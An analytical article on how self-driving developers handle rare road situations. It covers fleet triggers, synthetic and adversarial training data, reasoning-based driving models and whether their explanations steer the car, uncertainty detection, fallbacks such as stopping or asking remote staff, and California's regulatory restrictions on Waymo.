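Tesla still uses triggers to capture rare cases, according to EVBase's *tesla unveils advanced ai and simulation tools*, which covers a company presentation from October 2025. The fleet now generates 500 years of driving data a day. If that figure measures time on the road, the cars produce as much driving as the whole 2021 dataset about once a minute. Annotators and computers can process only a small part of it, so the choice of triggers now matters more.

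Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reproduces Tesla's release notes from April 2026 for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. Tesla used "infrequent events from the fleet" to improve how the car handles objects that hang or lean into its path. It also used difficult examples from the fleet to train the software on complicated traffic lights. Tesla also promises a better response to school buses, but the notes give no failure rates.

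*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account that a car running a later release, v14.3.7, failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. One account cannot show how often this happens, but a railway crossing is as predictable as a school bus's stop arm, and Tesla had been collecting rare cases for more than six years.

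In November 2026 Tesla claimed that version 15 of FSD had reduced critical interventions by drivers 25-fold. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no baseline. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, cites an estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles before the update. Tesla credits a new image-processing network trained on millions of internet videos, so even if the claim is accurate, it is weak evidence for collecting rare cases from the fleet. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, does not describe the problem as nearly solved and, according to Teslarati, wrote that "the long tail is sooo long, that most people can't grasp it".

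### Choosing which recordings to train on

Engineers can also select recordings after collecting them, by showing the network some more often than others. On average, this has the same effect as giving those recordings more weight in the loss.

In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared several ways of choosing rare examples for offline reinforcement learning. In this method, a model learns from recorded driving which actions lead to high rewards, instead of only copying the driver. The study's rewards favoured progress and penalised getting too close to other road users, leaving the planned path and moving at a red light.

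The study used three signals to decide which moments deserved more practice:

- **Hand-written rules** gave high scores to abrupt movements, converging paths, nearness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and crowded scenes.
- **Model disagreement** measured how much five simpler models differed over what to do. Each had learned by imitation from a different 80% of the data.
- **Rare actions** were accelerations and turns that drivers seldom made, whatever the reason.

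Guillen-Perez applied each signal to single moments and to whole scenes, giving six methods. He trained each model on more than 100,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, then tested its driving in closed loop in Waymax, a simulator that uses the same data. The table shows the results for single moments.

| How the study chose examples | Collisions | Left the road | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|
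| Uniformly | 16.0% | 29.5% | 15.0% |
| Uniformly, with some imitation | 14.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 8.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Model disagreement | 5.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Rare actions | 6.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% |

Choosing whole scenes worked less well, with collision rates of 8.5% to 11.5%, but still beat uniform sampling. The study's headline comparison is between 16.0% and 5.5%, but the models that used the signals also seem to have been trained partly by imitation, so 14.0% is probably a fairer baseline than 16.0%.

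The ranking of the three signals is uncertain. Guillen-Perez reports 1,000 test scenes, but every percentage in the results is a multiple of 0.5, which is unlikely to happen by chance with that many scenes. Either the study rounded the figures or it used 200 scenes. With 200, the two best methods had 11 and 13 collisions, a difference too small to rank them. Whether there were 200 scenes or 1,000, the gap between either method and uniform sampling is too large to be chance.

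None of these models could have learned to wait for a school bus, because their input described other road users only by position, speed, size and broad type. Even with richer input, the signals could miss these cases, because a driver waiting behind a school bus is standing still, which is among the most common actions in any recording. Disagreement would also miss them if all five models had learned the same wrong rule, such as driving off after a short stop.

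### Turning one camera into four

Many rare events are recorded only by dashcams, but a driving model usually needs footage from several synchronised cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing views from a front-facing video.

The system works out the camera's path in metres and smooths it. It then estimates the distance to each visible point and calculates where that point would appear to the other cameras. It uses the current front image for the side cameras and earlier front images for the rear cameras, because what was ahead of the car a few seconds ago is now behind it. A video generator fills in everything the front camera never saw, one view at a time, using the views it has already produced to keep the scene consistent.

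Liu and colleagues used the results to fine-tune Alpamayo-R1, another version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, and tested it in closed loop in the company's AlpaSim simulator. The synthetic data combined real front views with generated side views.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random recordings and real rare events | 0.764 | 0% |
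| Random recordings and synthetic rare events | 0.748 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues describe a test on 53 rare events, each run twice, but their percentages do not fit that number. The percentages fit 18 runs: 8 at complex intersections, 2 with cyclists, 6 with uncommon vehicles and 2 in work zones. Weighting the scores by those numbers also reproduces the printed averages, except that the original model seems to be missing one run. If they did run each event twice, the table may cover only nine events.

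A collision rate of 11.1% over 18 runs means two collisions, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. By the rule of three, having no collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 17%.

The fall from ten collisions in 17 runs to two in 18 is much better evidence, but it came from random recordings. Liu and colleagues present the rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748 as the benefit of their synthetic data, though the random recordings produced about 85% of it. It is fairer to compare 0.748 with 0.716, the score with random recordings. Synthetic views came close to real ones in this test, but the test was too small to show that either kind of rare data prevents crashes.

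Adding rare events from Waymo's dataset had mixed results. With synthetic views, the score rose from 0.717 to 0.765 for uncommon vehicles but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections, where the model also had a collision. Liu and colleagues think the score fell because the Waymo clips showed the wrong kinds of intersection. The clips contained 52 examples of temporary or poorly marked routes and none of people directing traffic, compared with 671 and 62 in NVIDIA's data. Real side views from Waymo produced a similar fall, so the generator probably did not cause it.

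Generated views can also omit the reason for a driver's decision, a problem the scores do not measure. For example, a driver may have stayed in lane because a motorcycle was alongside, but if the front camera never saw it, the generator has no information that it was there. Training on the real decision without the reason for it could encourage the causal confusion described earlier.

### Training against an adversary

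OpenLongTail needs a recording of each event. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which generates new events by training two models against each other. One model drives the car, and the other controls nearby traffic and is trained to make the first perform badly.

An adversary that could do anything would simply ram the car, and the driver would learn little. ADV-0 therefore starts from a model of ordinary traffic and aims for this distribution:

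adversary's probability of a path ∝ ordinary probability × e^(−J/τ)

J is the driver's total reward when another vehicle takes that path, and τ controls how strongly the adversary prefers paths that hurt the driver. Suppose that J runs from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1:

| Path of the other vehicle | Ordinary probability | Driver's reward | Adversary's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal merge | 99% | 1.0 | 3% |
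| Aggressive cut-in | 1% | 0.2 | 97% |
| Impossible swerve into the car | One in a billion | 0 | Less than one in a million |

The cut-in goes from rare to dominant, while the impossible swerve stays negligible even though it would hurt the driver most.

Simulating every path would take too long, so ADV-0 generates a set of candidates and estimates J by comparing them with paths the driver took recently. It uses the harder candidates more often and trains the traffic model to prefer them. As the driver improves, the adversary searches for new weaknesses. It targets the driver's whole reward, so these include getting stuck and leaving the road as well as crashing. In the experiments, an adversary that always chose the worst candidate overwhelmed the driver, while one with a very high τ behaved almost like random traffic.

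The researchers trained drivers with six learning algorithms in the simulator MetaDrive and tested them in five kinds of traffic. The average crash rate was 24.0% after training with ADV-0, 27.9% with CAT, an earlier adversarial method, and 32.0% on replayed recordings. ADV-0 keeps its advantage over replayed recordings when the test against its own training adversary is left out, at 22.8% against 30.7%. In ordinary replayed traffic, the crash rate was 15.9% after training with ADV-0 and 20.9% after training on replayed recordings.

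The team also searched real recordings for dangerous or unusual scenes and replayed them in the simulator, with the other vehicles reacting to the car. Driving models trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for models trained on replayed recordings. This is better evidence than a test against invented traffic. But both results show that these research models are far from usable in a real car. The models also received no camera images.

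The paper includes a theorem that connects training to performance on real roads:

real reward ≥ reward against the adversary − [γ√2/(1 − γ)] × V × √D

V is the highest total reward the driver can expect, D measures the average difference between the adversary's traffic and the ordinary traffic model, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the ordinary traffic model.

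The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the term in brackets is about 140. If the adversary doubles the frequency of a one-in-a-hundred manoeuvre, D is about 0.004, and the amount subtracted is almost nine times the best possible reward. The evidence for ADV-0 therefore comes from its test results.

### Waymo's generated scenes

Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes, to produce camera images and lidar data. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

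Engineers can change the car's actions in a scene, for example to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe what they want in words, such as a different time of day or snow on a tropical street. The system can also convert dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, which keeps the scene closer to a real event.

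Waymo gives no figures for how much rare examples improve its driving. One of its examples from February 2026 shows a flooded suburban street, but in May the company still had to recall its cars over flooded lanes. Waymo does not say whether it had used flood scenes to train or test the cars. A picture of a flood helps only if engineers also vary the water depth and road speed, and check that the car stops. For school buses, the company still collected data from real buses in Austin.

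### Knowing what to look for

All these methods need some signal that an example is worth having. Tesla's engineers write triggers, and Guillen-Perez's best method uses disagreement between models. ADV-0's adversary searches for scenarios that lower the driver's reward. If that reward includes no penalty for passing a stopped school bus, producing that situation does not advance the adversary's objective. Zarei and colleagues automated the search for backgrounds that confuse a detector, but they still chose the objects (a white car, a lorry and a drone) and wrote the descriptions of fog, glare and snow.

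Reliance on simulation also limits these results. Guillen-Perez, Liu and colleagues, and ADV-0's developers all measured success in simulation, where a model can benefit from quirks of the images or the simulated traffic. Tesla and Waymo have cars on the road, but their accounts do not compare failures per encounter before and after the extra examples, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement carries over to real roads.

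The best reply to the first objection is that engineers only have to list the parts of scenes, not whole scenes. A list of 50 objects, 20 kinds of movement, 10 kinds of weather and 30 road layouts has 110 entries but gives 300,000 combinations. A generator that places people at random will eventually put one next to a light pole, the position that caused a detector to fail in Koopman's slides.

Generating rare examples works well when a simple check can detect the failure, such as whether the car hit a person. It works less well when the correct action depends on how the parts of the scene are related. A generated scene has no human driver to copy, so somebody has to specify what the car should have done. For example, if a road worker is holding up a stop sign, a car that stops and then drives on because the path is clear will pass every collision test, even though it should have waited.

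## Can general knowledge and reasoning stand in for missing examples?

A generated scene does not come with the right action, but for many rare situations the right action is already written down. Drivers' handbooks explain how long to wait for a stopped school bus, and many web pages repeat the rule. A model pretrained on that text might need few or no recordings of stopped buses. Its performance would then depend more on how often people write about a situation than on how often a fleet encounters it.

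The chip maker NVIDIA built its Alpamayo driving models on the hope that general knowledge and reasoning can stand in for missing examples. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA argued at the CES trade show in 2026 that the long tail requires models that can "safely reason about cause and effect", especially in situations outside their training experience. For such reasoning to help with a school bus, a model has to recognise the bus's signals, connect them to the rule and plan a path that obeys it before the car reaches the bus.

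### How Alpamayo-R1 gets from images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model from late 2025 that writes a short explanation before it plans. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the steps:

1. An image encoder turns each camera image into about 160 tokens.
2. A language model called Cosmos-Reason takes those tokens and the car's recent movement, and writes about 40 tokens of reasoning. In one example, it explains that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.
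3. A path decoder starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them, in five to ten rounds, into a plan for about the next six seconds. It works from the language model's internal values for the images, the movement and the reasoning.

The decoder can use the images directly, so nothing in this design forces it to follow the explanation. Training has to create that link.

Cosmos-Reason had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and the physical world. NVIDIA then added three training stages. In the first, the model learned to output paths from recorded driving. In the second, it used 700,000 video segments to learn to imitate written explanations paired with human drivers' paths. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote many of these explanations. Each had to name a decision from a fixed list. It could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before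 the decision, because otherwise the model might have learned to cite events that had not happened yet.

The third stage used reinforcement learning. The model produced several explanations and paths for each scene, and training favoured those with higher rewards. A larger AI model graded each explanation, a set of rules checked whether the explanation and path described the same manoeuvre, and a safety reward penalised dangerous paths.

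| Training | Explanation grade (0–5) | Match between explanation and path (0–1) | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations only | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanations and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, the explanations' grades improved, but they described the car's actual path less accurately. The reward for agreement between explanation and path corrected this. However, NVIDIA seems to have measured agreement with the same rules it used for the reward, so the improvement may be smaller on an independent test.

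### What the explanations added

To measure the benefit of reasoning, NVIDIA fine-tuned a small version of the model with and without explanations, before any reinforcement learning. On difficult scenes, explanations reduced the path error by 13%, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. A version that named its manoeuvres without giving reasons reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain came from choosing a manoeuvre first. All three errors are for the best of six planned paths, which is generous because a car can drive only one.

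In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between events was almost the same with explanations (0.87 km) as without them (0.86 km). The other road users followed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but does not report how far it went.

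Examples still mattered a great deal. As Liu and colleagues found, fine-tuning on more recordings prevented most of Alpamayo-R1's collisions in long-tail simulations.

### A planner outside its training data

Yang, Li and colleagues (July 2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, tested how well reasoning transfers to unfamiliar data. In their planner, a small network estimates from the image how difficult the scene is. In easy scenes, the planner chooses a manoeuvre at once. In difficult ones, it takes a slower route and first fills in a fixed form covering the conditions, the critical objects, the free lanes and its intended action.

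The planner is based on Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with four billion parameters. Before any driving training, the model chose the right manoeuvre in only 17.8% of the test scenes, compared with 58.4% for a simple rule-based planner. Unfamiliar labels for the manoeuvres may explain part of the gap, but general knowledge alone was not enough. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the model's score to 80.1%.

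Yang and colleagues then tried the planner on six outside sets of 96 to 108 scenes each.

| Test set | Correct manoeuvre | Explanation consistent with manoeuvre | Difficult scenes sent down the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 80.1% | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| Night driving | 71.3% | 88.5% | 19.8% |
| Complex intersections | 69.4% | 87.5% | 20.5% |
| Dense city traffic | 68.7% | 86.2% | 21.2% |
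| Construction zones | 66.8% | 89.1% | 16.7% |
| Rain or snow | 59.7% | 80.9% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs | 56.9% | 78.8% | 38.6% |
| Average of the six outside sets | 65.5% | 85.2% | 25.1% |

The overall fall is too large to be chance, but sets this small have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the two lowest results are too close to rank. None of the six accuracy figures corresponds to a whole number of correct answers in a set of that size, so they may be averages over repeated runs.

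Yang and colleagues think the planner gives too little weight to traffic signs because they are small, stand near the edge of the image and barely overlap the strip of road ahead. Their software for preparing the training data marked an object as critical if it overlapped the strip that the car later drove through, which a roadside sign usually doesn't. The list of risky conditions in their definition of a difficult scene also omits signs, though it includes traffic lights, darkness, bad weather and construction zones.

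Skipping the reasoning when it was needed probably explains only a small part of the fall. On the original test set, reasoning about every scene raised accuracy by four points compared with never reasoning. Even if the whole gain came from difficult scenes, skipping the reasoning in 39% of them would lower accuracy by about two points, but accuracy on sign scenes was 23 points lower. The planner's score for identifying the relevant objects and conditions also fell, from 88.5% to 65.2%, and more reasoning helps little if the planner has missed the sign.

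An explanation can also be wrong even when it matches the planner's manoeuvre. For example, the planner might miss a stop sign, describe the road as clear and drive on.

### Does the explanation steer the car?

An explanation can match a path without having caused it, because the model computes both from the same images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link by changing the explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and letting the model plan a new path from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

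In Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, changing the stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than rewording did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the explanation had at most 19% as much effect. The comparison is harsh because a model without cameras loses almost all its information about the scene. A shift of 0.64 metres can matter on the road, and it shows the explanation has some influence. In AutoVLA, a model from another team, deleting the explanation changed the path more than reversing its meaning did.

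The researchers also checked whether unedited explanations named the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's did in 66 of 74 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models, because they often describe small shifts within a lane, and on a road that curves left, a car can move to the right of its lane and still end up further left. The version of Alpamayo-R1 tested also hadn't gone through reinforcement learning, so it was never trained with the matching reward. But Alpamayo-1.5 had, and it did no better.

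When the researchers erased an object mentioned in an explanation, such as a stopped lorry, the new explanation no longer mentioned it, so the models were describing what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the new explanation.

Other studies also suggest that a driving model's stated reasoning doesn't determine its path. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations and its path stayed the same, although they tested only one scene. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) concludes that driving models learn to plan from shortcuts in their text input, such as the description of the car's state, and that their reasoning is a "plausible but non-causal byproduct".

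Strengthening the link by training explanations to fit ordinary driving may weaken the general knowledge that was supposed to help with rare cases. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with their general counterparts. The models that lost the most ability to answer questions about causes, including Alpamayo-1.5, had received rewards that tied their reasoning to recorded paths. The losses were smallest when the rewards graded answers separately from driving. Four models are too few to settle the matter.

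### Does the knowledge arrive in time?

Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path, including 70 to write its explanation. A car at 65 mph travels about three metres in 99 milliseconds, so this delay is acceptable. But the delay grows with the length of the explanation. One ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds to write, and the car would travel 20 metres in that time. NVIDIA measured the model's speed on a workstation graphics card rather than a car's computer.

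In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model for the company's in-car computer. It has two billion parameters and generates an explanation only when needed. An AI-generated summary at the top of the post gives its delay as 160 to 190 milliseconds. The planner by Yang and colleagues took longer, 402 milliseconds on the fast route and 520 when it reasoned about every scene, although it ran on a data-centre chip.

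Short explanations are therefore fast enough for driving, but only if the model is small. In August 2026 NVIDIA released the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, partly as a teacher for models that fit in a car. It scored 0.433 on NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about driving scenes, while GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502. Alpamayo 2 Super's path error on difficult scenes was 0.911 metres, almost the same as Alpamayo 1.5's 0.916 metres. General models may already contain much of the knowledge that a car needs, but developers still have to transfer it to a small model and get that model to use it when planning a path.

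Reasoning only when necessary saves time, but the model must then recognise which scenes are difficult. Yang and colleagues' planner failed to do so in a quarter of the difficult outside scenes. But reasoning about every scene was 2.3 points less accurate on the original test set than reasoning selectively, perhaps because the planner reacted to minor or imaginary risks in easy scenes.

### Were the "unseen" cases unseen?

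NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in regions left out of its training data. The test shows that the model can handle new streets, but not that it can handle new kinds of situation. The explanations it was trained on used a fixed list of decisions, which already included the stops that traffic rules require for school buses and at railway crossings.

Yang and colleagues kept their six outside sets out of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they do not report checking what was in Qwen3-VL's pretraining data. The construction and traffic-sign scenes came from public datasets, so that data could have included some of those images. The other four sets were not public. If the traffic-sign images were included, they helped little, since the planner did worst on those scenes.

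Finding a situation in the pretraining data would weaken the claim that a model can work out what to do in situations absent from its training. It would not weaken the more modest hope that general knowledge can stand in for missing driving examples, since that hope depends on the pretraining data being broad. Developers could test this hope directly by removing every stopped school bus from the driving data, leaving the rule about them in the pretraining text, and counting how often the car waits until the stop arm folds back. Neither NVIDIA nor Yang and colleagues report such a test.

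### Where the companies stand

Tesla and NVIDIA rely mostly on one large learned model. Tesla says it trained version 15 of its driver-assistance software on internet videos, which is another way to bring in general knowledge. NVIDIA argued in August that separate models for planning, understanding scenes and labelling data make a system's behaviour harder to investigate. Both companies have a commercial interest in these models. Tesla sells the software, and NVIDIA gives its models away but sells the chips that train and run them.

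Zurvas (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* that the two companies will combine Alpamayo with separate safety software called Halos. NVIDIA therefore does not rely on the learned model alone.

Waymo also uses large learned models but adds more structure around them. The design it described in December 2025 uses Gemini's general knowledge in only one component and has a separate layer that checks each path. Waymo says purely end-to-end systems fall short of its safety standard, but it has a commercial reason to say so, since its taxi service depends on this design and competes with Tesla's. Waymo's low crash rate shows that such a design can work well in ordinary driving. But a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in January 2026, after the company had described the Gemini component, so having general knowledge in the system did not guarantee the right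 action.

Mobileye, which sells a competing approach, warns against relying on imitation and ever more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's May 2026 post accepts that end-to-end learning can still work but calls for "smarter approaches to data" and possibly new designs. Their calculation assumed that learning one rare event never helps with another. General pretraining is an attempt to make that assumption false, so their argument does not rule out NVIDIA's approach. The weak link between the model's explanations and its driving paths is a more direct problem for NVIDIA's approach.

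None of these positions rests on a comparison that changed only the design. The case for separate checks is that they can stop a bad path regardless of what the learned model has written, but they catch only the mistakes their rules describe. Yang and colleagues used nine such rules in training. One requires the car to stop for a stop sign, but none covers when it may drive on past a school bus.

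## What can a vehicle do when it does not understand the scene?

A safety rule catches only mistakes that somebody has described. For anything else, the software has to detect that a scene is unfamiliar and choose an action that is reasonably safe whatever the scene turns out to be. The car can slow down, stop or ask a person for help, and its operator can keep it away from conditions it handles badly.

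### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

The cheapest warning sign is low confidence. A classifier gives each category it knows a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Engineers can trigger an alarm when the highest probability the network assigns to any category is low. This works when the network splits its probability between two familiar categories, but it often fails for unfamiliar objects. Corbière (2022) explains in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* that neural networks tend to make over-confident predictions in situations they have not seen, when they should abstain.

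A network can be confident about an object it was never trained on, partly because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities leaves no share for "none of these". Suppose a network is trained to recognise only buses and lorries. It gives a school bus a score of 2 for "bus" and 0 for "lorry", which makes the probability of a bus 88%. A yellow crane with flashing lights has some of the same features more strongly, so its scores might be 4 and 0, which would make the probability of a bus 98%. Training doesn't discourage this, since the loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 100%, and no example penalises confidence about objects missing from the data.

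Corbière trained a second network to estimate the probability the first gave to the correct answer. If the first network gives "bus" 60% and "lorry" 40%, and the object is a lorry, the usual confidence score is 60%, but the second network's target is 40%. The second network's estimate predicted errors better than existing measures on several image datasets. Corbière used a different measure to detect unfamiliar objects as well, because confusing known categories is a separate problem from lacking knowledge.

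Another sign that a vehicle does not understand the scene is distance from the training data. Engineers compare the network's internal values for a new image with its values for training images, and treat a large distance as a warning. But those values reflect only the features the network has learned to use. If the network ignores stop arms, its values for a school bus with its arm out will be almost identical to those for a bus with its arm folded. A large distance also doesn't always mean the car needs to do anything unusual. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume may be far from anything in the training data, but the car only has to avoid hitting them, as it would any pedestrian.

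The third sign is disagreement. Engineers train several networks on the same task, with different starting values or different samples of the data. This group is called an ensemble. Its members tend to agree where the data left little room for choice, and can differ elsewhere. Suppose three networks score three possible paths past an obstacle, with a higher score for a path that an expert driver is more likely to take:

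| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6.0 | 1 | 12.7 |
| Swerve left | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4.7 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Slow down in lane | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 | 0.2 |

A planner that used only Network 1 would keep going, and so would one that used the average score. A planner that ranked paths by their lowest score would slow down. The variance, which measures how much the networks disagree, is high for the first two paths and low for the third. The car therefore has an option that every network scores acceptably, and it needs help only if the networks disagree about even the best path.

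As with the disagreement signal for choosing training examples, this gives no warning when all the networks have learned the same mistake.

### The CARNOVEL experiment

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of planning in CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. The models learned from demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. The models then had to drive through unusually angled turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a violation or a crash.

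| Scenes | Ordinary imitation | One network scoring paths | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (70 runs) | 66% | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills (40 runs) | 60% | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts (50 runs) | 20% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town (110 runs) | 5% | 47% | 65% | 63% |

The fairest comparison is between the second column of results and the last two, because those planners differ mainly in the number of networks. The ensemble did better in all four kinds of scene. The results do not show whether using the average or the lowest score works better, since each did better in two of the four and the margins of error are wide. But having several networks was not enough by itself. When the planner used the highest score that any network gave a path, it succeeded in only 6% of roundabout runs.

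Better perception would not have solved the problem either. Another model received the exact state of the simulated world instead of camera images. It succeeded in 65% of runs in the busy town, but on roads with unfamiliar shapes it succeeded in only 3% of runs at unusual turns and none at roundabouts.

The researchers also checked whether disagreement warned of a crash. In 50 crash scenes for each method, the ensemble's disagreement was a useful signal four seconds before impact, while the single network's own score was not. A car travelling at 30 mph can stop in that time. The researchers set the alarm threshold according to how many dangers it could miss, so the result is little guide to how often it would raise false alarms.

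In a second version, the car received a path from the autopilot whenever disagreement passed the threshold, and used it to update its networks during the drive. On the scenes where the ensemble had done worst, success rose as the autopilot supplied more paths. Filos and colleagues acknowledged that such updates can erase earlier learning and may need many examples. The autopilot was also an unusually convenient expert, because it was always available and could take over at once.

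These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current driving models are much larger and many have broad pretraining. The computing time needed for cautious planning is still a practical problem. Choosing from 64 typical paths made the planner 20 times as fast, but those paths came from familiar driving and worked noticeably worse in the new scenes.

### The cost of false alarms

Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In Waymo's logs, about one mile in 3,000 was difficult. Suppose a detector catches 95% of difficult miles and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would get about 630 correct alarms and 20,000 false ones, so only 3% of the alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary mile in 3,000.

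Tests on road images can make a detector look better than it would be in a car. Researchers usually set the detector's threshold to catch 95% of unusual pixels, then report the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags. In a two-megapixel image, a rate of 1% means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels, while a distant traffic sign may fill only 100.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after each one. If each of the 20,000 led to a 30-second question for remote staff, answering them would take about 167 hours a week, or one person working around the clock. If each led to an emergency stop, the cars would be dangerous to drive behind. Uber had its test car in Tempe wait a second before braking hard because of that risk.

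### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest response and usually the easiest to justify. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 29 metres from 45 mph. Driving slower also gives the software more time to collect images and resolve its uncertainty.

Slowing down is not enough when the right action is to stop or turn back. Waymo's cars slowed down for flooded lanes in 2026 but could still drive into them, and a car that should stop for a school bus may instead pass it slowly. On a freeway, a car moving much more slowly than the traffic around it may be hit from behind.

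Stopping is better if the danger is ahead and the place is safe. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition, but the risk depends on where the car stops. A parking space is usually fine, but a live freeway lane, a railway crossing or the middle of a work zone is not. A system that misunderstands the scene may be unable to tell which of these places it is in. If many cars stop at once, they can also block traffic in a city, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

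A car that stops may be legally required to move. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. A car that has stopped because it doesn't understand the fire engines and hoses around it would then need to drive out through them or wait for someone to move it.

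### Asking a person

Remote assistance lets a car draw on human judgement without a driver on board. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the technology is "highly automated" but has "a lot of human components behind the scenes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

As Koopman noted, this helps only if the car can detect when it needs help. In the school-bus passes that Waymo traced to its 2025 update, the software produced a clear but wrong plan, which would not trigger a request for help.

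Asking also takes time. At 65 mph a car covers 290 metres in the ten seconds that a quick answer might take, so it must be able to act safely on its own while it waits. But a car waiting at a stopped school bus can stay where it is.

Finally, the person can be wrong, as the assistant was in Austin in January 2026. A company could require two people to agree before a car moves past something that looks like a school bus. If each made a mistake in 2% of cases, independently, both would be wrong in only one case in 2,500. But they would be looking at the same video, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

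A safer system would require more evidence to move the car than to keep it waiting. If the remote assistant says the school bus's signals are on, the car stays put, so that answer needs no further check. If the assistant says they are off, the software could still refuse to move while the car's own cameras detect a stop arm. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but that is much less dangerous than wrongly passing a school bus. California's new regulations also set standards for remote staff, but training cannot help much if the assistant has a poor view.

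### Staying out

A company can avoid a situation altogether by leaving it out of the operational design domain. In California the domain is a legal limit as well as an engineering decision. Waymo had to get the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve a larger domain in November 2025 before it could expand into places such as San Diego and Sacramento.

The DMV used the same power to bar Waymo's robotaxis from California freeways. Its statement, reproduced in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), says the restriction took effect on 11 November 2026 and covers both passenger service and driverless testing. The department cited the construction zones and the police roadblock, and noted that Waymo's corrections after similar incidents in May had not prevented the new ones.

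To resume freeway driving, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The DMV has set no date for a decision. It did not wait for a crash before acting, which is sensible for rare failures because collisions come too late and too seldom to show whether a correction worked.

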